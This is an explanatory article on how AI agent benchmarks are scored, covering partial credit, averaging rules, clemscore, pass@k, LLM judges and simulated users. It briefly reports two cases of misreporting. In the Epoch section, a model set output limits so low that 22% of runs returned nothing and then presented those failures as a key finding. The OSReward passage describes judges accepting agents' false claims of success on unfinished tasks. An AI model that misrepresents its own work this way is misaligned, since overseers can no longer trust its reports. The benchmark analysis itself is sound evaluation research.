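Claude Sonnet 4.5 touched the mark slightly more often than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its failed episodes pulled its average final completion below that of random moves. A successful episode has a completion of about 1, so the failed episodes must average about −0.44 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini. When Claude failed, its hand typically ended much farther from the mark than it had started, while Gemini's ended closer.

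Peak completion alone would not show most of this. It can't fall below zero, because it includes the starting position, and any lucky step raises it. That is how random moves reach 0.274. A peak score therefore needs to be compared with a random baseline before anyone treats it as evidence of ability.

The final score is the right one for a user who wants a result, since a book that was on the shelf earlier but isn't there at the end is of no use to them. The gap between the peak and final scores still shows that a model came near the goal and then moved away. MirrorBench ends the episode automatically on success, so the gap there can't come from a model that finished the task and failed to notice. But the model may have misread the mirror image, so the gap alone doesn't show that it stopped pursuing the goal.

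### Goal states of unequal importance

The plain ratio gives every goal state the same weight. A tester who thinks some matter more can give each goal state $g$ a weight $w_g$ and divide the weight achieved by the total:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{g \in G \cap s_T} w_g}{\sum_{g \in G} w_g}$$

The weights are hard to choose. For the task of freezing orange juice, ScienceWorld's original scoring gave up to 100 points for a sequence of main steps and about one point for each supporting step, such as being in the same place as the juice. Ma and colleagues objected that models have to do many of these supporting steps but got almost no credit for them. They replaced the scheme with five equally weighted observations, so a model that enters the kitchen, opens the freezer and the fridge, and takes a temperature reading gets 80% of the credit before the juice freezes. This version is better for measuring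 how far a weak model gets, but it is a less reliable guide to whether the model froze the juice.

Adding up weights also assumes that each part keeps its value when another part is missing. WebShop, a simulated online shop, does not assume this. It scores a purchase by multiplying the share of matching attributes, options and price by a factor for the type of product, so buying the wrong type lowers the whole score even if the colour and price are right.

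Partial credit can still be too easy to get. On AgentBoard's version of the WebShop score, which also counts progress on earlier pages, GPT-4 scored 76.5% and the much weaker Vicuna-13b scored 73.3%, even though their success rates were 39.0% and 21.9%. Most of the progress score evidently came from things that both models could do.

### High partial credit without a finished task

Some tests record a lot of partial credit but no successes. In that case $q = 0$, the formula reduces to $\bar R = r$, and the whole average comes from failed episodes. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a hacking test with ordered checkpoints because no agent completed any of the ten main challenges in preliminary runs. In the full test, the best model averaged 35% of the checkpoints.

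In a more recent example, the research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt per task, with roughly the context a new employee would get and no human help. The score was the share of rubric items that the work satisfied, so a person rather than a program judged the goal states.

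The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. They also suspect that the models satisfied the easier rubric items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An otherwise tidy write-up of that experiment would satisfy several rubric items and still be wrong about its main result.

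Epoch later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for employees. A person still has to find and repair the faults in each piece of work, and the 65% average from October gives no estimate of how long that takes. The average therefore doesn't show that the leading models could take over about two thirds of the work.

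The absence of successes also needs careful interpretation, because if a test drops tasks once models can do them, its all-goals rate will stay near zero even while the models take over more of the work. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

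## Averaging over episodes, tasks and repeated runs

A benchmark usually reports one number for many episodes. To calculate it, the tester has to decide whether to give equal weight to each goal state, each episode or each task. The averages so far gave every episode the same weight, however many goal states it had.

Suppose a model plays two episodes. One has a single goal state, which the model achieves. The other has nine, and the model achieves one of them. The mean of the two achievement ratios is

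$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{9}\right)\approx 0.56$$

If the tester pools the goal states of both episodes instead, the model has achieved two out of ten:

$$\frac{1+1}{1+9}=0.20$$

Pooling makes the long episode count nine times as much as the short one. That is useful for measuring how much of the total work got done, but it makes the result depend on how finely the designers divided each goal. Laying a table could be one goal state or eight, one for each plate and fork, and with pooling the eight-part version has eight times the weight. Most AdventureGame tasks have three goal states, so the two rules give nearly the same score there. The scores can differ a lot on a benchmark where the number of goal states varies widely between tasks.

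### Runs, tasks and groups of tasks

The same choice comes up when a tester runs some tasks more often than others. If a model succeeds in nine of ten runs of an easy task and neither of two runs of a hard one, its success rate over all runs is 75%. Calculating a rate for each task first gives 90% and 0%, which average to 45%.

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) average in this second way in *EmbodiedLab*. In their test, models carry out 35 science experiments with a simulated robot arm. They average each task's runs first, then average across tasks. Extra runs of a task therefore make that task's estimate more precise without giving it more weight in the overall average.

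The overall score also depends on how groups of tasks are weighted. Thirty of the 35 experiments ask the model to determine something, such as a focal length, and five ask it to build the best design it can. The strongest agent's overall success rate is 41.4% with every task weighted equally, but would be 36.7% if the two groups counted equally. Clembench, the framework behind AdventureGame, instead gives each game equal weight in its overall score, so a game with few episodes can affect the total as much as a game with many.

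### The geometric mean in Crafter

All of these rules add up percentages, so five more points on an easy task are worth as much as five more on a hard one. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, chose a different rule for Crafter, a simple survival game with 22 achievements such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and finding a diamond. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$ at least once, the score $S$ is given by

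$$\ln(1+S)=\frac{\ln(1+s_1)+\ln(1+s_2)+\dots+\ln(1+s_{22})}{22}$$

This makes $S$ a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

The logarithm makes gains on rare achievements count for more. Finding a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of 0% adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the sum. Collecting wood in 95% of episodes instead of 90% adds $\ln(96/91)$, or about 0.05. The diamonds therefore add about 13 times as much as the extra wood. Hafner intended this, because he regards only the diamonds as a meaningful improvement.

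In a version with only two achievements, an agent that always unlocked one and never the other would score 9, while an agent that unlocked each in one episode out of ten would score 10. An ordinary mean would instead give them 50 and 10. The geometric mean favors breadth, so it is a poor guide for someone who needs an agent to do a particular thing every time.

The choice of average can also change a ranking. Among the learning algorithms Hafner tested, PPO, which occasionally collected coal and built stone tools, had a higher Crafter score than Rainbow (4.6 against 4.3) but a lower average reward (4.2 against 5.0). The average reward is roughly the number of achievements unlocked per episode. The margins of error on the rewards overlap, so this reversal may be chance, but Hafner warns that such reversals can happen because the agents learn from the reward and not from the score.

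Because of the added 1, the formula works as intended only with percentages. With rates written as fractions between 0 and 1, the improvement in wood would count about 2.6 times as much as the first diamonds, when Hafner meant it to count less. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, still uses the score. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports it next to the plain success rates and the reward, so readers can check whether a higher score came from rare achievements or common ones.

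### What to do with aborted episodes

Before averaging, a tester must also decide whether an aborted episode counts as zero, gets partial credit for the goal states that hold when it stops, or is left out of the average.

The first version of AdventureGame had 128 episodes, and in half of them the model had to write a plan for its next actions under each command. Jordan and colleagues sorted the episodes into successful, aborted and lost, where a lost episode is one in which the model wrote "done" with at least one goal state missing. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 57 episodes with 405 billion parameters and in 56 with 70 billion. But the program aborted 37 episodes of the larger model and only 7 of the smaller one, partly because the larger model left out the plan in episodes that required it.

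| Treatment of aborted episodes | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as zero (all-goals rate) | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| Drop (all-goals rate among the rest) | 62.6% | 46.3% |
| Partial credit (mean achievement ratio) | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| Clemscore | 31.7 | 41.4 |

The larger model is 16 points ahead if the tester drops aborted episodes and about 10 points behind on clemscore, a combined score explained below. On the other two measures the models are level. (The row for partial credit also includes partial credit for lost episodes, so it doesn't isolate the treatment of aborts.)

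Dropping aborted episodes is the hardest of these choices to defend, because aborts tend to happen in the harder tasks. Qwen2.5-32B finished 15 of the 16 easiest delivery episodes but only 4 of the 16 hard ones with an inventory limit, so an average over the episodes it finished would mostly reflect easy ones. In the extreme case, a model that broke the reply format whenever it couldn't find an object would score 100%.

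Dropping an episode is easier to justify when the test itself malfunctioned. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, a test of conversations that require tools, exclude cases in which the model judge returned an error. The tested model did not cause those errors. Gao and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent stops without submitting a result or uses up its budget, and they report partial progress in a separate score. Separate scores seem best, because the first records that the user didn't get the result, and the second still shows researchers how far the agent got.

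### Clemscore

Clembench ranks models by clemscore, which multiplies the share of episodes that were not aborted ("% played") by a quality score. As defined in *Clembench* (2023), the quality score covers only the episodes played to the end. Take a single game in which an episode is either won or lost, with $N$ episodes, $A$ of them aborted and $W$ won. Then

$$\frac{N-A}{N}\times\frac{W}{N-A}=\frac{W}{N}$$

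The product is simply the share of all episodes that the model won. An aborted episode costs the same as a lost one.

Splitting the result into two factors is still useful. In a game where one player describes a picture made of letters and the other draws it, GPT-3.5 played 97.5% of episodes to the end with a quality of 60.3, while GPT-4 played only 77.5% to the end but with a quality of 89.1. GPT-4 followed the format less reliably but drew better when it did. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) interprets the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, in the same way. The model played 28.57% of episodes to the end with a quality of 41.70, for a clemscore of 11.91, so a developer might work on getting it to finish games before improving its play.

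AdventureGame uses a different quality score, the all-goals rate. The outcomes that Jordan and colleagues list confirm that this rate already counts aborted episodes in its denominator. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in 73.4% of the 128 episodes, lost 12.5% and had 14.1% aborted. Its published quality score is also 73.4%, but it would be 85.5% if quality covered only the episodes played to the end.

The published quality score equals the share of successes for nine of the 14 models. For the other five, it is higher by the equivalent of one to three episodes, probably because it also counts aborted episodes in which every goal state held. This again implies that the score covers all episodes.

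Multiplying by the share of episodes played therefore penalises aborts a second time:

$$\frac{W}{N}\times\frac{N-A}{N}=0.734\times0.859\approx0.631$$

Replacing one of o3-mini's successes with a lost episode would lower its clemscore by 0.7 points, and replacing it with an aborted episode would lower it by 1.2. The heavier penalty for aborts shrinks o3-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had half as many aborts, from 6.2 points on the all-goals rate to 0.6 on clemscore. A tester may have good reason to penalize format errors heavily, for instance if another program has to read the model's replies. But a reader who interprets clemscore as the share of tasks completed will underestimate every model that had any aborts.

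*Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) describes how a training competition built on clembench combines scores from several games. The organisers average "% played" over all games, average quality over the games in which the model finished at least one episode, and multiply the two averages. Suppose a model plays every episode of one game with a quality of 80 and aborts every episode of another. Its score is $0.50\times80=40$. If it then learns to finish a tenth of the second game's episodes but wins none of them, the second game enters the quality average with a zero, and the score falls to $0.55\times40=22$. The score nearly halves even though the model has become slightly better at following the rules. Multiplying the two factors within each game and then averaging over games would avoid this drop.

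### One success in several attempts, or success every time

A language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Two measures summarise repeated runs of the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed.

Both have an estimator that needs only counting. Suppose the tester has run a task $n$ times with $c$ successes. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of those runs. Of these groups, $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes, so

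$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\qquad\qquad\text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 6 successes in 8 runs and $k=4$, there are 70 possible groups of four. None consists only of failures, since there are just two failures, and 15 consist only of successes:

$$\text{pass@}4=1-\frac{0}{70}=1\qquad\qquad\text{pass}^4=\frac{15}{70}\approx0.21$$

The same eight runs thus give both a perfect score and a score of about one fifth. The estimate of 1 means that every group of four among these runs included a success, but four new attempts could still all fail.

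Raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fourth power, which gives $0.75^4\approx0.32$, overestimates pass^k on average. The observed rate will sometimes be above the true rate and sometimes below it, and the fourth power magnifies the errors above more than the errors below. The counting estimator is unbiased if the runs are independent, because every group of four runs is then a fair sample of four attempts.

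For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates these numbers for each task and then averages them. Two models with the same average single-try success rate can have very different pass@4 and pass^4 scores. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on all three measures. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task has the same single-try rate, but its pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%.

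Pass@k is more useful when someone can recognise a success and discard the failures, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests, while pass^k is more useful for a customer-service agent that changes a real booking on its first attempt. Neither metric adds much information in AdventureGame, where a temperature of zero and fixed replies make repeated runs nearly identical.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two can diverge even on easy questions. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. A family score based on pass^4 requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

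The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their family pass@4 was 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of that drop is expected, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't measure performance on easy questions in general. Still, these models were well short of dependable even with a single-try score of 97%, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model unattended.

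Kelly and colleagues chose single-turn questions so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. In an interactive task, a model has to get several things right within one episode, so the same arithmetic applies even to a single run.

### From single goals to whole episodes

If a model achieves each of $m$ goal states independently with probability $p$, it achieves all of them with probability $p^m$. The actual all-goals rate can be higher or lower than this, and the difference indicates whether the failures cluster.

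In ToolTurns, each dialogue contains three requests from a simulated user, and a model judge decides whether the tested model resolved each one. The best model resolved 69.6% of the requests. Independence would predict that it resolved all three in

$$0.696^3\approx0.34$$

of the dialogues, and it did so in 39.8%. With 2,620 dialogues, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of six points. All nine models that Gholami and colleagues tested were above their own predictions, by about 6 to 8 points.

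A dialogue with one success is therefore more likely than average to contain others, but the clustering is mild. The model resolved the opening request in 74.7% of dialogues and the two follow-ups in 65.4% and 68.6%. If successes were independent, it would have resolved all three requests in 33.5% of dialogues. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would have done so in 65.4%, its success rate on the hardest request. It actually did so in 39.8%, only about a fifth of the way from the first figure to the second.

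Gholami and colleagues offer two explanations. Some problems may be harder than others, so that a model tends to resolve all of their requests or none. Alternatively, a model that finds the right tool and context early may find later turns easier. Only the second explanation would mean that success on one turn helps the model on later ones. A judge that was consistently too strict or too lenient on certain problems would produce the same pattern.

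Running each problem many times could separate these explanations. Across runs of the same problem, success on the opening request should predict success on the follow-ups if early success helps, but not if difficulty is the only cause. ToolTurns has one dialogue per problem for each model, so its results are compatible with either explanation.

In the first AdventureGame results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved all the goals in 12 of 16 episodes (75.0%) on both the easy and the hard deliveries without an inventory limit. On the easy ones it also achieved 75.0% of the goal states, so all four failed episodes must have scored zero. On the hard ones it achieved 91.7% of the goal states, so each failed episode must have missed exactly one. If the three goal states in an episode were achieved independently, the all-goals rate would be $0.917^3$, or 77%, for the hard deliveries, which is very close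 to the observed rate. For the easy deliveries it would be 42%, far below the observed rate. The easy result fits the earlier conjecture that one mistake about the furniture can spoil all three deliveries.

The choice between per-goal and whole-episode success can change how models rank, depending on the test. In ToolTurns, the two measures rank the nine models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, so the choice mainly affects how hard the benchmark looks.

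### How much sixteen episodes can show

Jordan and colleagues ran 16 episodes per experiment, and in the first version several of the results for individual models were 62.5%, or 10 successes. The standard error measures how far such a figure typically lies from the one that a very large number of similar episodes would give. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent episodes, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.625\times0.375}{16}}\approx0.12$$

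or about 12 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 82%.

The standard error of the difference between two models near this level is about 17 points, so even a 30-point gap would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. In the easy experiment with planning and no inventory limit, the five models with detailed results ranged from 50.0% to 68.8%, or 8 to 11 successes, so that experiment alone provides almost no basis for ranking them.

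All 128 episodes together allow firmer conclusions. o3-mini led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.2 points on the all-goals rate, but the standard error of the difference was 5.7 points, so the order of the top two is still uncertain. GPT-4o was 14.1 points behind Claude, more than twice the standard error, so that gap is probably real. Because the models played the same tasks, a tester can get a more precise comparison by counting only the tasks on which one model succeeded and the other failed. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder for every model, but it requires the result of every episode, not just the percentages.

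Counting goal states instead of episodes doesn't solve the problem. Sixteen episodes have 48 goal states, but on Claude's easy deliveries the three in each episode were always either all met or all missed, so the 48 gave no more information than 16 results.

*Clembench* acknowledges that its experiments have few instances, which its authors chose to reduce costs after seeing no very large deviations in the results. Small differences on its leaderboard still need careful interpretation. For the untrained Qwen3.5-2B, *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* reports an official clemscore of 13.05 and a local one of 11.91. A one-point gain from a training method would be smaller than this 1.14-point difference between two evaluation runs of the same model.

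Repeating the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from a model's inconsistency between runs. If a model always solves ten of sixteen tasks and never solves the other six, it will score 62.5% however often the tester repeats them. That score is exact for those sixteen tasks, but as an estimate for other tasks of the same kind, it still has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

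## Scoring goals pursued in conversation

A program can check whether a plant is on a table, but not whether one friend has persuaded another to come on a trip. For goals like this, testers usually have a language model judge the transcript. When the goal involves money, they can measure the price or the donation instead.

### Ratings from 0 to 10

In *SOTOPIA* (2023), by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, pairs of agents role-play characters with private goals. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. The agents have up to 20 turns, and either can leave early. OpenAI's GPT-4 then reads the transcript and rates each agent on seven dimensions, including goal completion (from 0 to 10), believability and keeping secrets.

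No price for the chair meets both the buyer's target and the seller's. If they settle on $85, the judge has to decide how much of their goal each achieved, and the definition of the score includes no rule for this. A score of 7 therefore doesn't mean that an agent achieved 70% of anything countable.

To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had several people rate each of 200 episodes. GPT-4's goal scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.71 when models played the characters and 0.78 when people did. The correlation was higher for goal completion than for any other dimension, and for secrets it was only 0.22. But a correlation would stay the same if GPT-4 added two points to every score. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it rated higher more often than lower.

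*SocialGym* (2026) compares the same kind of rating with the results of competitive games. The player with the better result had the higher overall rating in 92.5% of 15,501 pairs, counting ties as half. Because the transcripts included the results, this shows that a judge can read a stated outcome, but it is weaker evidence that a judge can score most conversations, where nobody states who succeeded.

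The judge's errors can also differ between agents. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on conversations to which GPT-4 had given high goal scores. On hard scenarios, GPT-4 then gave the trained model 5.71 and an agent based on GPT-4 itself 5.89, while people gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and the other agent by 0.64, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not fix the comparison.

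### A verdict on each user goal

A workplace chatbot has no stated goal to score against, so the judge must first work out what the user wanted. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for AIDA, an assistant for Amazon employees. A single session might contain a question about company policy, another about a project and a request for a translation. Language models divide the session into these separate goals and mark each reply as a success or a failure. A goal succeeds only if every reply within it does.

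Piskala and colleagues call the share of successful goals the Goal Success Rate, the same name AdventureGame uses for its achievement ratio. In their sample, AIDA succeeded at 1,488 of 1,915 goals, or 77.7%. The rate was 66% for goals that took more than one turn.

The rule is stricter than a check of the final state. A goal fails even if the employee gets the right answer after rephrasing the question, because an earlier reply was bad. This makes the 66% hard to interpret. Piskala and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the complexity of longer conversations, but bad replies also make people rephrase, which turns a one-turn goal into a failed multi-turn goal. So some of the gap would appear even if longer requests were no harder.

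The score also depends on how the models divide a session into goals. If one of three requests fails, the score is 67% when the requests count as three goals and 0% when they count as one.

Three models vote on each label, and a person decides when all three disagree. This can happen only for labels with more than two options, such as the cause of a failure, because three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. In a separate check, human reviewers disagreed with the models about goal boundaries or the quality of replies in 13% of conversations. That figure does not show whether the models overstated or understated success, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than 77.7%.

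In role-play, a tester can also ask the participants whether a goal was met. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) asks the agent itself, the other agents in the scene and outside judges a yes-or-no question about each goal. It compares models by the outside judges' majority vote, because a model may overestimate its own performance.

### Changing the interface of a conversation

In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues asked whether training models for multi-step tool use also helps them pursue goals in conversation. They used both judged scores and measured amounts.

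Normally, the harness records a model's words as assistant messages and its partner's replies as user messages. If the model reasons privately before it speaks, the harness usually drops that reasoning from later turns. In Tool-Mediated Interaction, the model instead speaks by calling a tool, the partner's reply comes back as the tool's result, and all earlier reasoning stays in the record. The goals, permitted actions and partners stay the same, and the model gets no extra training.

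Chen, Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash in four environments:

- 14 hard SOTOPIA scenarios
- emotional support for 331 simulated people
- persuading a partner to give part of a $2 payment to Save the Children
- buying goods listed on Craigslist

Three runs of each assignment under each of three conditions produced 15,678 episodes. The table leaves out the bargaining results, which come later.

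| Model and condition | SOTOPIA goal score (0–10) | Emotional support (0–4) | Mean donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chat without reasoning | 7.92 | 1.47 | $0.63 |
| Qwen, chat with reasoning | 8.19 | 1.69 | $0.68 |
| Qwen, tool interface | 8.66 | 1.90 | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek, chat without reasoning | 8.02 | 1.50 | $0.66 |
| DeepSeek, chat with reasoning | 8.09 | 1.72 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek, tool interface | 8.41 | 1.92 | $0.69 |

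The tool interface had the best average everywhere, but some of the gains are small. DeepSeek's donations rose by about two cents over chat with reasoning, which is no more than the typical variation between repeats of the whole test. The goal scores rose by 0.47 and 0.32 points, less than the 0.78-point difference between the judge's errors for two agents in SOTOPIA-π. The judge's errors may well be smaller here, because the judge was a different model, GPT-4o, and the agents were not trained on its scores. Still, the goal scores alone would be weak evidence of an improvement.

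An agent's goal score can rise even when the agent does not achieve its stated goal. In one scenario, an agent invites someone on a weekend trip. The invitation failed in every condition, but the tool interface still raised the goal score for both models, probably because the agents more often agreed on firm plans for a later trip. Qwen with reasoning did so in 13 of 15 episodes with the tool interface, against 6 of 15 in ordinary chat. A person might also give some credit for such plans.

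The donation results depend on a stopping rule. Each episode ended when the partner first decided to donate, so a persuader that began by suggesting a small gift might never get to ask for more, although the prompt listed that tactic as an option. With 88 of the 200 simulated partners, Qwen opened with an amount below $1 in ordinary chat with reasoning but not with the tool interface. These partners gave an average of 21 cents more with the tool interface, enough to account for Qwen's whole gain. The 96 partners to whom Qwen mentioned no low amount in either condition gave one cent less with the tool interface. The tool interface's advantage might have been smaller if the conversations had continued after a first small gift.

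The tool interface also preserves earlier reasoning, so Chen, Lin and colleagues ran 2,613 more episodes in which Qwen kept its reasoning in ordinary chat. Qwen did worse than with the tool interface in all four environments, with a goal score of 8.01 and a mean donation of $0.67, so keeping the reasoning doesn't explain Qwen's gains with tools. DeepSeek keeps earlier reasoning only when it calls tools, so they could not run the same control on it.

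### Three measures of the same bargaining

No judge scores the Craigslist episodes. Let $t_b$ be the buyer's target price, $t_s$ the seller's higher target, $m$ the midpoint between them and $p$ the price they agree on. The buyer's margin is

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m-p}{m-t_b} \qquad \text{with} \qquad m=\frac{t_b+t_s}{2}$$

For the antique chair, $t_b$ is $80 and $t_s$ is $90, so $m$ is $85. A price of $82 gives the buyer a margin of

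$$\frac{85-82}{85-80}=0.6$$

Paying $80 earns a score of 1, paying $85 earns 0 and paying $90 earns −1. A price below the target earns more than 1, and an episode without a deal scores 0.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also report the agreement rate, which is the share of episodes that end in a deal, and the success rate, which is the share that end in a deal at or below the buyer's target.

| Model and condition | Agreement rate | Success rate | Mean margin |
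|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chat without reasoning | 91.3% | 12.2% | 0.40 |
| Qwen, chat with reasoning | 92.2% | 13.2% | 0.51 |
| Qwen, tool interface | 91.2% | 28.8% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek, chat without reasoning | 97.2% | 1.8% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, chat with reasoning | 97.2% | 7.2% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek, tool interface | 95.3% | 16.0% | 0.51 |

DeepSeek without reasoning tied for the highest agreement rate, but it also got the worst prices, and about 95% of its episodes ended in a deal above its target. The tool interface slightly lowered both models' agreement rates but more than doubled their success rates compared with chat with reasoning.

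Margin can also rise with little change in success rate. Reasoning raised Qwen's margin in ordinary chat from 0.40 to 0.51 but its success rate by only one point, which is within the variation between repeats. Qwen got better prices, but most were still above the target and so didn't count as successes.

On the margin measure, a buyer scores higher by walking away than by accepting a price above the midpoint. Accepting $88 for the chair scores −0.6, for example, while walking away scores 0. Yet a buyer who needed the chair might prefer to pay the $88.

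The better prices came from lower opening offers. Chen, Lin and colleagues compared the tool interface with chat with reasoning on assignments where both reached a deal in all three runs. With the tool interface, opening offers were lower by 3.7% of the listing price. The price then rose more during bargaining but still ended about 2% lower. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 sometimes opened at its exact target of $454, so its offers could only go up, while people with the same goal started at $400.

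A judge may give a near miss a high score even though a success rate would count it as a failure. In a SOTOPIA scenario where the buyer hopes to pay about $14, ten episodes with the tool interface opened below that price and closed at $14.50 to $16. Their average goal scores were 8.0 for Qwen and 8.2 for DeepSeek. Two episodes in ordinary chat also opened low but ended without a deal, and they scored 3. All twelve would have failed under a strict $14 target.

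### How well judges agree with people

Judges can agree with people most of the time and still miss most failures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of tool use with images, has one judge that checks whether the simulated user behaved properly. A human annotator passed 90 of 100 conversations and the judge passed 79, and they agreed on 77. Two raters who passed conversations at those rates at random would agree on about 73. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

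$$\kappa=\frac{0.77-0.732}{1-0.732}\approx0.14$$

The judge caught only four of the ten failures. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the annotator in 90 cases, more than this judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

Judges agree with people much more when the criteria for success are written down. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that works from a list of subgoals, although it counts ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figures. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) adds a yes-or-no checklist to SOTOPIA's ratings. With such methods, the quality of the written criteria limits the quality of the score.

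When judges err, they are often too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in which judges recognise good work but miss much of the bad. For agents that operate computers, *OSReward* (2026) found that two thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks accepted as successes, and that this was every judge's most common error. The verdicts depended far more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. A judge that reads the transcript can therefore accept a false report of success, which a database check is meant to catch.

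The tester's prompt can make the judge even more lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a study of questions about videos, a judge shown mostly acceptances as example verdicts passed 86.0% and 83.0% of answers on two datasets, 29.5 and 19.5 points more than people passed. Showing it mostly rejections had almost no effect.

Judges can also be stricter than humans. The main judge in MM-ToolSandBox, which decides whether the agent succeeded, passed 34 of 100 episodes, while most human annotators passed 44. Evaluators need to measure whether each judge is too lenient or too strict on each kind of task.

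Voting among judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. The majority of three judges that are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if their errors are identical. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges' errors overlap, so a larger jury added little. This weakens the case for the three-model votes in "Mind the Goal" and AgentSense.

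### How much the simulated user matters

A model's score also depends on its conversation partner. In one SOTOPIA episode, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2 had to find a mutual friend, but Llama-2 kept failing to answer GPT-4's questions. Both models failed, even though GPT-4 tried to steer the conversation back to the task.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger difference than many published gaps between agents.

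Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks, three from each success level from 0% to 100%. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with an average of 50% on the same tasks with a simulated customer. The 67.0% and 75.9% scores are not comparable because these 18 tasks were harder.

The averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. On tasks that the agent had never completed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this would happen even if simulated and real customers behaved the same, since the agent can fail a task five times in a row by chance, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 30.8%.

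The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. So there is no single human success rate that a simulated user should reproduce.

In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier. They volunteered more details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.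 Success rates were lower than with people for four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

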